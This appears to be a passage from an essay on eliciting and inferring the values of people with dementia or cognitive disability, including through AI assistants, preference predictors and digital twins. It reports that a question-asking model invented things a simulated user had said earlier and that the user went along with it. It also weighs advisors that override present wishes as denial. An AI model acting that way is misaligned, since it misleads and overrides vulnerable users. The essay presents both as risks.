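Pictures reduce how much a person has to remember and put into words. The best-known method is Talking Mats, developed at the University of Stirling. The interviewer introduces a topic, such as meals, and puts a scale of symbols along the top of a textured mat. The person places a picture of each option under the symbol that matches how they feel about it, as *TalkingMats as a decision aid to promote involvement in choice and decision-making* describes. Their earlier answers stay in view, and they can move a picture if it seems to be in the wrong place.

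Early studies were encouraging but small. *Methods and approaches to facilitate inclusion of the views, perspectives and preferences* reviews one in which people with moderate dementia understood more, engaged more and stayed on topic better with the mats than in ordinary conversation. People with late-stage dementia showed most of these benefits too, but their conversations took longer. In another study, with 18 people with dementia and their carers, the mats increased satisfaction with the discussion, but *Shared decision-making for people living with dementia in extended care settings* notes that the carers felt more involved than the people with dementia did.

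The first randomised trial of Talking Mats found no benefit. In *Talking Mats and self-perceived involvement for service recipients with dementia*, Bångsbo, Dunér and Olsson (2026) assigned 101 people in Swedish home care to planning conversations with or without the mats. Afterwards the two groups felt equally involved and equally satisfied. Both gave high scores, which left little room for improvement, and the same trained staff held both kinds of conversation, so the training may also have improved the ordinary ones. About a quarter of participants did not complete the first round of questions, and about a third did not complete the second. Staff were less enthusiastic after using the mats than straight after training, and some thought it unrealistic to use them for a whole needs assessment.

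People with more severe dementia reported feeling more involved. Bångsbo and colleagues take this as a sign that Talking Mats may help as dementia advances. The result could also reflect acquiescence, since researchers read the questions aloud and people who are less sure of an answer may give the more favourable one. The trial measured how people felt about the conversation, but did not check whether the mats brought out their views more accurately. *Appraising the quality of tools used to record patient-reported outcomes* points out that Talking Mats has no fixed content and had not gone through the usual tests of a measuring instrument.

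When people express their preferences by placing pictures, they can respond only to the pictures someone chose to bring. AssistiveWare, which publishes guidance on communication aids, describes the case of Anna, who could not speak after a stroke. Her sister wanted her at home with carers, her son wanted a nursing home, and her daughter wanted to take her in. Using photographs and drawings of what daily life might contain, Anna showed that she wanted company of her own age and did not want to live with her children. The family then found an assisted living home, which none of them had suggested. The case illustrates the point without proving it, but Anna could not have expressed these preferences if the pictures had shown only the three homes her family proposed.

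### Choices between concrete things

A question like "Would you rather have lunch with the others or in your own flat?" demands less than a scale does, because Rosa only has to picture two things and say which she prefers. After she has made enough of these choices, a program can work out how much weight she gives to company, privacy, cost and so on without asking her directly.

Most of the evidence comes from patient decision aids, which are leaflets or websites that help people choose a test or treatment. Many include a value-clarification exercise, in which the user rates, ranks or trades off what matters to them. Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues (2021), in *Clarifying Values*, reviewed randomised trials of 43 such exercises. Overall, the exercises reduced the share of people who chose against their own stated values by four percentage points. They also reduced decisional conflict (how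 torn and unsure people feel about a choice) by a fifth of a standard deviation, usually considered a small effect. Open discussion did not do especially well. In one trial with people with advanced cancer, it improved communication about future care but left them more distressed.

The best results came from programs that ask how much each feature matters and then calculate which option fits. Witteman and colleagues warn that some of this success may be built in, since the program shows people which option matches the values they have just entered. The problem is worse for someone with poor self-insight. If the barrister from the first section rates family highest and takes the job that scores best for family life, his choice counts as a success in the trial, whether or not he then spends his weekends with his family. When researchers compared exercises directly, they also found that different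 exercises produced different rankings of what mattered, so an exercise probably helps to create some of the values it seems to discover.

*Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* (Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues, 2024) compared concrete choices with ranking and with information alone. The study asked 282 people who had had other cancers to imagine having early lung cancer and to choose between surgery and a precise form of radiotherapy. One group only read about the treatments, another also ranked six features of them, and a third also worked through twelve pairs of unnamed treatments, with the program choosing each pair based on earlier answers. Neither exercise made people feel clearer or less torn. Those who compared pairs were more likely to prefer the treatment that fitted their top priority, although the researchers devised that measure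 after collecting the data. Comparing pairs seemed to reduce both conflict and mental effort among people who considered themselves bad with numbers, but to increase both among those who considered themselves good with numbers. This result was exploratory and the choice was hypothetical, but it suggests that designers who pick the format that suits them may pick one that doesn't suit their users.

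The pairs also shifted people's preference between the two treatments by more than a point on a scale of 0 to 10, though the paper's text and its table disagree about which treatment gained. Radiotherapy was always on the left and surgery on the right, so a habit of favouring one side would have counted as a preference, much as it did with the stockings. An assistant should ask again another day with the order swapped. If Rosa picks the same side both times, the assistant should discard both answers.

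Swapping doesn't help someone who isn't really comparing the options. AssistiveWare describes Sara, a schoolgirl who was asked to choose a friend to invite home and would pick the first name or agree to all of them. She made a clear choice when she and her mother looked through photographs and videos and talked about each friend. She needed more time with each option before choosing.

### Trying an option out

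A short trial requires almost no imagination. Rosa spends two nights in the sheltered flat and finds out whether she minds the noise. A trial also suits the barrister, because it does not rely on his account of his priorities.

There is little evidence for trying an option as a way of learning someone's values. None of the thirteen formats that Witteman and colleagues list involves trying anything, and Jane, who found her flat that way, is a composite. A trial can also mislead, because the first weekend anywhere may be lonely just because it is the first, and staff may be unusually attentive to a visitor. Rosa may have forgotten the stay by the time someone asks about it, so the assistant should ask "Are you enjoying this?" while she is there and record the answer. Some options, such as surgery, cannot be tried first.

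### Dialectical support

These formats mostly spare people from having to discuss their values. Some bioethicists object that many people with cognitive disabilities can reach and apply their own values through dialogue if someone structures it well enough. They call this "dialectical support" and developed it for decisions about joining medical research. It is the main reply to the assumption that these users cannot take part in dialectic.

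On this view, deciding by one's own values is a skill, and people who have always been protected have had little chance to practise it. Support can help in two situations. The first is when a person's values have changed or the person has lost track of them. For example, a woman with middle-stage Alzheimer's disease has spent years in a study of rare tumours, with annual scans and biopsies, and her husband believes she would want to continue because she has always liked helping others. He could ask whether helping others still appeals to her even when it means giving something up, or whether she would now prefer to spend her good days with the family. If she snaps that the study is a waste of time, he should take that seriously, but raise it again when she is calmer and remind her of what she used to care about.

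In the second situation, the value is too vague to settle the decision. Berta has Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that affects her development, muscles and arteries. She values her physical independence and is uneasy about a heart study that would put her in hospital for a week at a time. Her parents could ask what she does that makes her feel independent, and what she would miss in hospital. If being confined frightens her because of something in her childhood, the hospital stays are a serious objection to joining. If she mainly wants to keep her muscles strong, the hospital might arrange exercise, and joining the study could even serve what she values.

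The supporter does most of the mental work that a Socratic advisor leaves to the user, remembering what came earlier, picking out the value that bears on the decision, and turning it into a question about a particular study or flat. The person only has to deal with one thing at a time. An assistant could ask Rosa, "Is it the gardening you'd miss, or having a bit of outdoors that's yours?" She wouldn't have to defend her answer, which would show whether a shared garden could replace her own.

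The proposal is supported by argument and hypothetical cases, not by a trial. Its proponents limit it to people who can generally access, express and discuss their values, which excludes people like the man with moderate dementia in the first section. For people with lifelong severe or profound cognitive disabilities, *Paternalism, Supported Decision-Making and Expressive Respect* argues that letting a surrogate decide often shows more respect.

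Even within those limits, acquiescence is a problem. When the husband reminds his wife that she has always liked helping people, he also hints at the answer he expects, and if she is unsure she may go along with it. The proponents know that helping someone reach her values can turn into imposing them, so they suggest more than one supporter and written summaries that a neutral person can check. An assistant can easily keep summaries, but it will not know Berta as her parents do. Open discussion also had modest results in the decision-aid trials, which suggests that good conversations about values are difficult even when one side is trained.

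Dialectical support gives good reason to reject the blanket assumption. Someone who cannot sustain a dialogue may still be able to answer one well-prepared question from it, and the answer may matter a great deal, though it may not be accurate.

### Letting the system choose the question

If Rosa will answer only two questions in a morning, the system needs to choose them carefully. In adaptive elicitation, the system asks the question that it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. *BED-LLM* (2025) describes a version for language models. The system starts with a prior, which is a set of probabilities for what the user might want. It estimates how much the possible answers to each question would shift those probabilities, asks the question with the largest expected shift, updates the probabilities and repeats. "Do you want to feel safe at home?" scores close to zero, because Rosa would say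 yes whatever else she wanted.

Test designers used adaptive questioning long before chatbots, but language models removed the need for a fixed list of questions. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin, Noah Goodman and Jacob Andreas had a model interview people in ordinary language about what they wanted. More recent systems combine language models with explicit probabilities.

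The system in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) first learns from complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. People who like detailed explanations often like worked examples too, so the system can use one answer to predict answers to questions it never asks. After five questions, its replies matched users' preferences 80.8 per cent of the time, against 68.5 per cent for a language model that had learned to ask questions by trial and error. Most of the gain came from the learned connections. Choosing questions adaptively saved only about one question per conversation, which is half a morning for Rosa.

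The users in this experiment were simulated, and their preferences concerned how an answer should read, such as how much detail it gave. Preferences about where to live may not be as closely correlated. If the profiles came from younger and healthier people, the system would also fill the gaps in Rosa's profile with what those people tend to want. When Bose and colleagues made the simulated users more forthcoming, the model trained by trial and error began to invent things the user had said earlier, and the simulated user went along with it. A real user who tends to agree, and cannot remember what she said on Monday, might do the same.

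*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring values in the ordinary sense. It used World Values Survey answers from people in the United States and Britain about religion, politics, work and other topics. Its system chose which survey questions to use and stopped after 6 per cent of the questionnaire, yet it kept 94 per cent of the benefit of having a person's full set of answers. A standard adaptive test kept at most 42 per cent. The benefit was moderate. With full answers, the part of the system that infers values predicted a person's other answers 8.7 percentage points better than with somebody else's. The system used answers that people had already given to a long survey, so nobody yet knows how it would do with a tired person answering live.

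### How many questions Rosa would need

Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Rosa puts company first and a 50 per cent chance that she puts privacy first. It asks her about concrete things, such as lunch, visitors and a shared lounge, and each answer reflects her real priority 80 per cent of the time.

If her answers reflect her priority 80 per cent of the time, each answer favouring company multiplies the odds on company by four. Starting from even odds, two such answers make them 16 to 1, so the assistant can be 94 per cent confident. If her answers reflect her priority only 60 per cent of the time, each one multiplies the odds by 1.5. The assistant can then be 69 per cent confident after two agreeing answers and 88 per cent after five, and it needs six to pass 90 per cent.

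Six agreeing answers in a row would also be unusual with that much noise. Each answer that points the other way cancels an earlier one, so only one side's lead over the other counts, and a lead of six takes many answers to build up.

| Answers that reflect her priority | Lead needed to pass 90% | Confidence at that point | Questions needed on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 94% | 3 |
| 70% | 3 | 93% | 6 |
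| 60% | 6 | 92% | 25 |

At two questions a morning, 25 questions would take nearly a fortnight. People who give the noisiest answers need more questions than others but can tolerate fewer, and choosing the questions well cannot fully solve this. A better format may help more. By the usual measure of information, a first answer that is right 80 per cent of the time removes nearly ten times as much uncertainty as one that is right 60 per cent of the time. If photographs or a quieter room moved Rosa from the bottom row of the table to the top, she would need about 22 fewer questions.

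The calculation makes several assumptions that favour the assistant. It treats Rosa's answers as independent, but a bad mood could affect all five answers she gives in one morning. It allows for only two priorities, when she may have six. It also assumes that the assistant knows how reliable her answers are. VISTA, for example, learns how answers relate to values from ordinary survey respondents, who may differ from her. If an assistant treated Rosa as 80 per cent reliable when she was really 60 per cent reliable, it would be 94 per cent confident after two matching answers, when it should be 69 per cent confident.

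Repeating a question is a poor way to find out how reliable someone's answers are. Two answers to the same question would agree 68 per cent of the time at the higher reliability and 52 per cent at the lower, so it would take dozens of repeats to tell the two levels apart. Repeating questions would also make someone who always says yes look perfectly reliable. It is safer to assume that answers are noisy unless there is good evidence that they aren't.

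### When to stop asking

Bose and colleagues stop after five questions. Xu and colleagues stop when the expected benefit of the best remaining question falls below a set fraction of the first question's. A system could also stop at a fixed level of confidence, such as 90 per cent, but this would be a bad rule for Rosa, since it would question the most easily tired users longest.

For these users, it makes more sense to stop asking when no likely answer would change what happens next. Suppose there are two sheltered housing schemes nearby, one with communal lunches and one that is very quiet. If Rosa has time to visit both, the assistant does not need to know which she would prefer, and 69 per cent confidence is enough to decide which to see first. Selling her house is different because even at 92 per cent there is about one chance in twelve that the assistant has her priorities the wrong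 way round, and a week's stay would probably tell her more than another dozen questions. Whatever its confidence, the assistant should also stop when she is tired, because her answers after that are likely to be the noisiest.

The assistant will therefore often have to act on an uncertain profile. The entry should record that Rosa leans towards company, that this is based on two answers given on two mornings, and that the opposite may be true. The assistant can then look for options that would be tolerable either way, such as a flat with its own front door down the corridor from a shared lounge. It can also look for evidence without asking her more questions, using her records or people who know her, though that evidence has its own faults.

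## Inferring values from records, models and relatives

Rosa has given the assistant two answers about company and privacy, and she may not want to give many more. The assistant might be able to infer some of her other preferences from her messages, bank statements and medical notes, from her niece, or from statistics on what other women in their late seventies prefer. Bioethicists have discussed this kind of inference since 2007, mostly for unconscious patients. Nearly all the evidence therefore concerns medical treatment, and applying it to a choice of home takes some guesswork.

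### What relatives know

When patients cannot decide for themselves, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, who in many countries must choose what the patient would have chosen. Ethicists call this standard substituted judgement. Researchers test how well surrogates meet it by giving a patient and a relative the same hypothetical scenarios and comparing their answers. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, cite a systematic review in which surrogates misjudged the patient's preference in about a third of cases. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, say that surrogates do only slightly better than chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically better.

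When relatives don't know what someone wants, they may substitute their own priorities. *End-of-life care values and treatment preferences among Japanese breast cancer patients* compared the priorities of 218 patients with those of their families. Independence in daily life mattered to 88 per cent of patients and 65 per cent of relatives, and not being a burden mattered to 75 per cent of patients and 59 per cent of relatives. Longer life mattered to more relatives (52 per cent) than patients (37 per cent). If Rosa's niece is unsure what her aunt wants and goes by what she herself would want for her aunt, she will probably lean towards the flat with the alarm.

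The niece's account is still useful. Suppose that after Rosa's two answers the assistant is 69 per cent confident that Rosa puts company first, and that the niece is right two times in three. The assistant's confidence rises to 82 per cent if the niece agrees and falls to 53 per cent if she disagrees. These figures hold only if the niece has her own grounds for her view, and she may just be repeating what Rosa told her that same tired morning. It helps to ask the niece about specific incidents rather than for her overall opinion. For example, the assistant could ask what Rosa did the winter she broke her wrist, and whether she was pleased when people kept dropping in. The assistant can compare an incident with other evidence, and Rosa may remember it too. Whether the niece should also take part in the decision is a separate question.

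### Predicting from similar people

Annette Rid and David Wendler set out the Patient Preference Predictor in 2014, because surrogates are often wrong about what a patient would want and often find deciding distressing. It would begin with a large survey in which, as Funer and Hempeler describe it, people would give their demographic details, state of health, general attitudes and relevant experiences, and say what treatment they would want in various hypothetical situations. A statistical model would identify which characteristics go with which choices. When a patient could not decide, staff would enter that patient's characteristics and get a probability that the patient would want a given treatment.

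Rid and Wendler considered three roles for this number. It could be a discussion aid for doctors and surrogates, a weak default, followed unless a surrogate objects, or a strong default, followed unless there is a compelling reason to think it contradicts the patient's values. The choice matters a good deal to the family, because a grieving husband could treat a 70 per cent prediction as one point in a discussion if it were only an aid, but would have to overturn it if it were a default.

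*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,169 people who imagined that a car accident had left them unable to make decisions. About 79 per cent supported using a predictor and 15 per cent opposed it.

### Predicting from the person's own record

Critics objected that the survey is about other people. Earp and colleagues discuss S, a woman of 26 who has been in a persistent vegetative state since a cardiac arrest. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. The predictor might predict that most young women like her would refuse it, but S could be one of those who would accept it.

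Their Personalised Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, would use material about S herself, which could include her emails, blog posts and social media, treatment decisions in her health records, her earlier answers to hypothetical medical questions, and her choices in specially designed games. Developers could add relatives' answers, and could also train the underlying model on population surveys. They would fine-tune a large language model on the material, which means training an existing model further so that its output comes to resemble the new text. They could give health records more weight than shopping history by training on them more times.

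Relatives or doctors could then question the model. It would predict which treatments S would want, how she would want others to decide for her (for example, how much say her family should have), and how strong and certain these preferences are. Earp and colleagues intend it to support human surrogates, not to replace them.

### How much a predictor knows about one person

Suppose 80 patients in 100 want a certain treatment. A program that always predicts "yes" is right 80 per cent of the time without knowing anything about anyone. Compare it with a program that does use personal information:

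| | Always predicts "yes" | Uses personal information |
|---|---|---|
| Right about the 80 who want treatment | 80 | 70 |
| Right about the 20 who refuse it | 0 | 10 |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| How often a predicted refusal is right | Never predicts one | 50% |

The two programs have the same accuracy, but only the one on the right can pick out people who differ from the majority. It may not be the better choice, because it is also wrong about ten people who want the treatment, and they may die if the treatment is resuscitation. A designer has to know how often a program makes each kind of mistake and how much better it does than always guessing the most common answer.

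In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) present the first preference predictor built with machine learning. They used survey data from 1,811 older people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. They trained one model on demographic facts, another on data that health records are likely to contain, and a third on richer information about personal preferences. All three predicted the participants' choices more accurately than their partners did, with accuracy of up to 70.6 per cent.

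Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023), in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, analysed 1,469 people from the same Swiss survey and found that 65.2 per cent wanted resuscitation. The two samples are not identical, but a program that always predicted "yes" would probably have come within five or six percentage points of the best model. Relatives are usually right about two thirds of the time, which is hardly better than always predicting "yes", though that figure comes from other studies and other questions. The model may have outperformed partners mainly because partners predict these wishes poorly.

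The answers it was predicting were also unreliable. Only 9.3 per cent of Meier and colleagues' respondents correctly judged how unlikely a 70-year-old is to survive resuscitation outside hospital, and those who did were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse it. The question did not mention any illness, but people largely refuse resuscitation when a survey specifies a condition such as terminal cancer or advanced dementia, according to *Older adults’ medical preferences for the end of life*. Even if a model predicted every answer correctly, a doctor could still learn little from it about what someone with advanced dementia would have wanted.

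### Simulations of individuals

Researchers have gone further with language models that answer as a particular person, often called digital twins. In the best-known study, Park and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 people for about two hours each, then gave a language model each transcript and had it answer survey questions as that person. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that on a general survey of attitudes, the simulations matched people's answers 83 per cent as well as people matched their own when asked again. This rose to 86 per cent when the model also had survey answers, and was 74 per cent when it had only demographic facts. In economic games, the simulations reached 66 per cent.

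These percentages are adjusted because people do not answer a survey in quite the same way two weeks later. The researchers divided the model's accuracy by how consistently each person answered. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite a figure of about 85 per cent from this study and suggest that similar accuracy in medicine would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But surrogates' scores are not adjusted in this way, so the two are not directly comparable. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), another set of twins scored about 88 per cent with the adjustment and 71.7 per cent without it.

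The largest test so far had disappointing results. Peng, Gui and colleagues (*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, 2025) ran 19 new studies with 1,784 people who had already answered more than 500 questions, and gave the same studies to their digital twins. Accuracy measures how close a twin's answer was to the person's. On a scale of 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.83. Correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did the same.

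| Information behind the prediction | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None; answers picked at random | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| A language model that knew nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| The same model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| The same model with answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The extra answers added almost nothing to the accuracy achieved with the 14 demographic facts alone. They raised the correlation to 0.20, which is still weak and corresponds to about 4 per cent of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues also found that the twins' answers varied too little and relied on stereotypes.

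Ordinary messages may be no better than questionnaires. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four models people's Facebook posts and had the models answer a personality questionnaire as each person. Answers based on the posts were not consistently better than the models' default answers or general population tendencies, and longer extracts did not reliably help. The models did best with people near the average and tended to fail with those at one or both extremes, where personal information ought to matter most. The models tested, including GPT-4, are now old, so current ones may do better.

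A language model may be more useful for applying values that someone has already written down. *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations* tested this on simulated patients. Reviewers gave the model's recommendations 3.92 out of 5 for medical plausibility and 3.58 for reflecting the patient's recorded values. Scores were highest when the record was in short, ordinary prose, which is a good reason to keep Rosa's value profile in plain sentences. Because the patients were simulated, they could not be asked whether they agreed with the recommendations.

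The richest simulations also need a lot of material from the person. Rosa will not sit through a two-hour interview, and the 500 questions took people nearly two and a half hours on average. Unless she did something similar years ago, her twin would have to rely on whatever records she happened to leave.

### What past behaviour shows

Rosa's bank statements suggest that for ten years she has bought lunch for one and eaten it at home, but they don't show why. She may value privacy, as an assistant could easily conclude. She may have started eating alone when her husband was ill and never stopped. She may have had no alternative if the nearest lunch club closed when the bus route did. Or she may have wrongly thought that the club was only for churchgoers. She will probably avoid a communal dining room if she likes privacy, but she might love it if one of the other explanations is true.

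Repetition does not help much, because one closed bus route could explain all ten years of lunches. The assistant would learn more from occasions when Rosa had a real choice. If a neighbour offered her a lift to the club every Thursday and she always found an excuse, her refusals would be better evidence of what she wants than the receipts are. The barrister's eleven working weekends are ambiguous in the same way. He may care about his career more than he admits, or he may work them because he has a large mortgage and an unpleasant head of chambers.

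Medical records can also misrepresent patients' values. Refolo and colleagues note that patients sometimes choose against their own values because they are frightened, do not understand the options, or feel pressure from family or doctors. In the United States, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) attributes the difference partly to cultural preferences and partly to a historical mistrust of medicine. A model that treats a missing order as a wish for treatment cannot distinguish preference from mistrust. Records also tend to leave out the preferences of marginalised patients, so designers should not assume that a patient with no recorded preferences has no strong views.

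### A prediction is not a decision

Critics of both predictors say that even a correct guess leaves something out. Funer and Hempeler put the current choice of a patient who has capacity above any decision by a surrogate. In their ranking, a surrogate should first follow wishes that the patient stated earlier, while they had capacity. If there are none, the surrogate should follow the patient's presumed wishes, inferred from their values, past choices and remarks on related subjects. If nobody can infer these, or if the patient never had capacity, the surrogate should choose what is in the patient's best interests.

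Both predictors produce presumed wishes, however accurate they become. Funer and Hempeler give two reasons for ranking these below stated wishes. A statement is more direct evidence, and it is also an act. Someone who writes an advance directive, a document that sets out what should happen if they lose capacity, is making a decision as well as describing their preferences. A will is also a decision, and executors follow it even if they think they could have guessed what the dead person would have preferred.

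Funer and Hempeler therefore want more effort put into advance care planning, in which people work out their wishes for future treatment with health professionals while they still can. Earp and colleagues reply that health services have promoted this for decades with limited success. They cite a review that found no evidence that planning makes care more likely to match patients' goals. Some people's wishes also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites another review in which most patients' wishes for the end of life stayed stable but about 30 per cent changed unpredictably.

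Funer and Hempeler have the stronger argument about what counts as a decision, and Earp and colleagues are right that few people make one in advance. Earp and colleagues take an idea from their commentators that might satisfy both sides. The predictor could draft an advance directive, which the person would then correct and approve while still able to. That would suit Rosa, who may have some good years in which to do this.

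Rosa's approval would need careful checking, though, because she could approve a draft just because it sounds reasonable. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), participants tried an AI agent for advance care planning, and agreement with it was 86.7 per cent. Such agreement may be unreliable, given that the volunteers in the earlier experiment defended moral opinions that experimenters had secretly reversed. The assistant might instead show Rosa two plausible versions of an important line and have her choose.

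### Reasons, and the documents behind them

Another objection is that a predictor may get the right answer for the wrong reasons. On a strict version of this view, a decision made for someone should rest only on considerations they would have accepted. Earp and colleagues answer that it helps a family to know whether a grandfather would want treatment in a coma, even if they never learn why. They add that a personalised patient preference predictor (P4) could offer reasons. For example, it might cite a 1990 email in which the patient, sad that a friend's father could not communicate after a stroke, wrote that he would never want to be kept alive like that.

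Marchegiani (2026) argues instead, in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, that if such an email exists, the family should read it. If it doesn't, the model will fill the gap with patterns from its general training, in something close to the patient's voice, and nobody will be able to tell. Fine-tuning also loses context, because the model learns to imitate jokes and complaints after a bad day along with considered statements.

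Her alternative is a search tool, the Patient Preference Retriever. It would search the person's documents for passages that bear on the decision and show them word for word, with their date, source and context, sorted into for and against. The family and doctors would then decide what the passages mean.

The dilemma is a little oversimplified, because a hundred small choices might together reveal a preference that the person never put into words and that a search for quotations would miss. But Peng and colleagues' results suggest that current models infer very little from such patterns, and a model's mistakes would be harder to spot than a misread email. The search tool has another advantage for Rosa, because the assistant can read her an old message and ask her about it. The assistant would still have to search for messages on both sides of the question and check who wrote them, since her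 niece may have been typing for her.

The record may also misrepresent the person. People present themselves selectively on social media, and their posts may reflect their audience more than their values. Earp and colleagues accept this, but say that people also try to look good in front of doctors and family when they plan their care. They would use interviews and health records as well, and leave out any source the person had objected to. This only partly solves the problem, because an assistant can discount a boast on Facebook but cannot make up for the missing record when someone with low literacy has written almost nothing for thirty years.

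Earp and colleagues also concede that they want to identify the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, which may differ from the one the patient would have chosen. If someone refused injections only because of a morbid fear of needles, doctors should not withhold drugs given by drip once that person is unconscious. This seems right, but it complicates the testing of any predictor. Tests such as the Swiss one compare predictions with what people say they would choose, fears and false beliefs included, so a program that discounted the fear would score lower.

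### When the user can answer back

Because Rosa is awake, the assistant can ask her permission before it opens her messages, and it can ask separately for each source. She might allow access to her calendar but not her bank statements. Earp and colleagues point out that a P4 could run on a local machine, so that private material need not go to an outside company. An assistant could also run locally.

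The assistant can also turn each inference into a small question. After finding the lunches, it could ask, "You've mostly had lunch at home. Was that how you liked it, or was there nowhere to go?" This offers her two explanations and lets her supply a third. If she corrects the assistant, the profile should record both the correction and the evidence it contradicts. It is harder to decide how much weight the correction deserves against something she said clearly ten years ago.

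People who cannot discuss an inference about their values may still react when someone acts on it. Someone with advanced dementia may relax at a piece of music or keep leaving a crowded dining room. Earp and colleagues think surrogates should ask about such a patient's current attitudes, because they may hint at what the patient used to want and may also deserve consideration in their own right. Unconscious patients give no such signs, so studies of predictors for them offer little guidance on how to use these signs.

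### People who have never stated their values

Some people have never been able to say what they value. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgement into two steps: working out what the patient would have decided with capacity, and treating that as the right choice. For Sesha, who has had a severe cognitive disability all her life, the first step has no clear answer. It requires imagining her with quite different abilities, and there is no reason to think that this imagined woman would want what Sesha wants.

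Statistics are not much help either, because the surveys behind the Patient Preference Predictor record the views of people who could complete a survey, which may be a poor guide to the wishes of someone who could not. In Funer and Hempeler's ranking, decisions for Sesha rest on her best interests. Her preferences still matter because, as Refolo and colleagues note, satisfying people's preferences is often strong evidence of their well-being and may be part of it. *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes using AI predictors to improve best-interest decisions.

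For Sesha, the most useful data would be observations of what she seeks out and what distresses her, made by people who see her often and in more than one place. An assistant could help them record these observations and notice patterns, such as Sesha being calm on days when she hears Beethoven and agitated on days when a new carer is there. It should record who observed what, because her mother and a new carer may interpret the same sound differently.

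## Handling conflict between present wishes and earlier or inferred ones

When the assistant asks Rosa on Monday whether she would like to move to the sheltered flat, she says yes, but on Thursday she says no. Lang's Anchoring Problem is the general form of this difficulty. An advisor can "drop anchor" by holding to the values it has on record, but if it always does this, it will go on advising people by values they have given up. It can instead "chase the horizon" by following whatever the user says now, but an advisor that always does so will go along with every passing mood and excuse.

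Any of Lang's three explanations for such a disagreement could fit Rosa. The model may be wrong, perhaps because she said yes on Monday to be polite. She may have changed her mind since. Or she may be mistaken about herself or weak-willed, and dread of the upheaval may lead her to deny that she wants to go.

Lang draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard for his account of weak will. She distinguishes two kinds of conflict. A visitor with one day in a town may want both to hike and to hear the orchestra, and she has to choose only because there isn't time for both. A vegetarian who loves meat has a deeper conflict, because by her principles the taste of meat should not count at all. Lang concludes that an advisor need suspect weakness of will only in conflicts like the vegetarian's. Rosa's wishes look more like the visitor's, since she wants a garden and no stairs, and a ground-floor flat with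 a small garden would give her both.

When a user is really divided, Lang's advisor sides by default with the standpoint they have thought through and endorsed. The user can still overturn this default, and sometimes should. For example, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while sincerely believing that this is wrong. His impulse to help is better than the principle it violates, even though he can defend only the principle.

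### A burden that some users cannot meet

Lang's remedy, co-reasoning, requires a user who disowns a recorded value to give reasons to think they have changed, though they need not defend the new value itself. This burden of proof is heaviest for sudden, large changes. Rosa's change took three days and concerns where she will live, and her only explanation may be that she doesn't fancy it any more.

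A calculation with invented percentages shows how the burden affects someone like her. Suppose 100 people disown a recorded value, of whom 50 have really changed and 50 are making excuses. Among articulate people, 90 per cent of those who have changed and 30 per cent of those making excuses can explain themselves to the advisor's satisfaction. Among people who struggle to explain anything, the figures are 20 and 10 per cent.

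| | Real changes turned down | Excuses turned down | Real changes as a share of all those turned down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articulate users | 5 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 13% |
| Users who struggle to explain | 40 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 47% |

When an articulate user fails to explain a change, that is good evidence that they haven't really changed. When someone in the second group fails, the chance that they have really changed drops only from 50 per cent to 47, yet the advisor turns down four out of five real changes in that group. Requiring an explanation also does little to check the barrister, who could explain very well how his priorities had shifted whether or not they had.

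The third diagnosis, that Rosa is in denial, can explain away any objection. If she insists that she never wanted the flat, the assistant can reply that a person in denial would insist too. If she gives a reason, it may treat the reason as an excuse. If she gets upset, it may decide that she feels she is betraying her real wishes, when she is only upset at being pressed. An assistant should not act on this diagnosis unless it has decided beforehand what would count as evidence against it. For example, if Rosa turns the flat down and is still content with her decision a week later, the assistant should drop the idea that she was in denial.

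Matthieu Queloz (2025), in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas*, objects that the two sides of this exchange are unequal. He imagines an advisor telling a user that she felt differently on 132 earlier occasions and that her present denial is an outlier. No user could match that memory, and many would give in. Lang (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, agrees that the user would find the advisor's claim hard to resist, but thinks it should be hard to resist. If thirty friends and relatives told the user the same thing, or if she found the same pattern in her own diary, she ought to take it seriously.

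Lang's answer is reasonable for someone who can review and question the record, but Rosa can't. Her record may also be weaker evidence than the views of thirty friends. The friends would have formed their views in different places, whereas all 132 entries might come from one assistant asking Rosa the same question, and she likes to agree. Also, the first report of a real change of mind is bound to be an outlier.

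Lang does build in some protection. His advisor has no veto, so Rosa can turn down the flat whatever its models contain. He also accepts that people sometimes cannot explain why they feel differently today, in which case the advisor waits for more evidence.

These qualifications protect Rosa's freedom to act, but while the assistant waits, the old model still shapes its advice. If it still relies on Monday's yes, the assistant may spend the following week suggesting removal firms. It would do better to mark the entry as disputed and stop basing advice on it until it knows more.

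### Earlier and present selves in dementia

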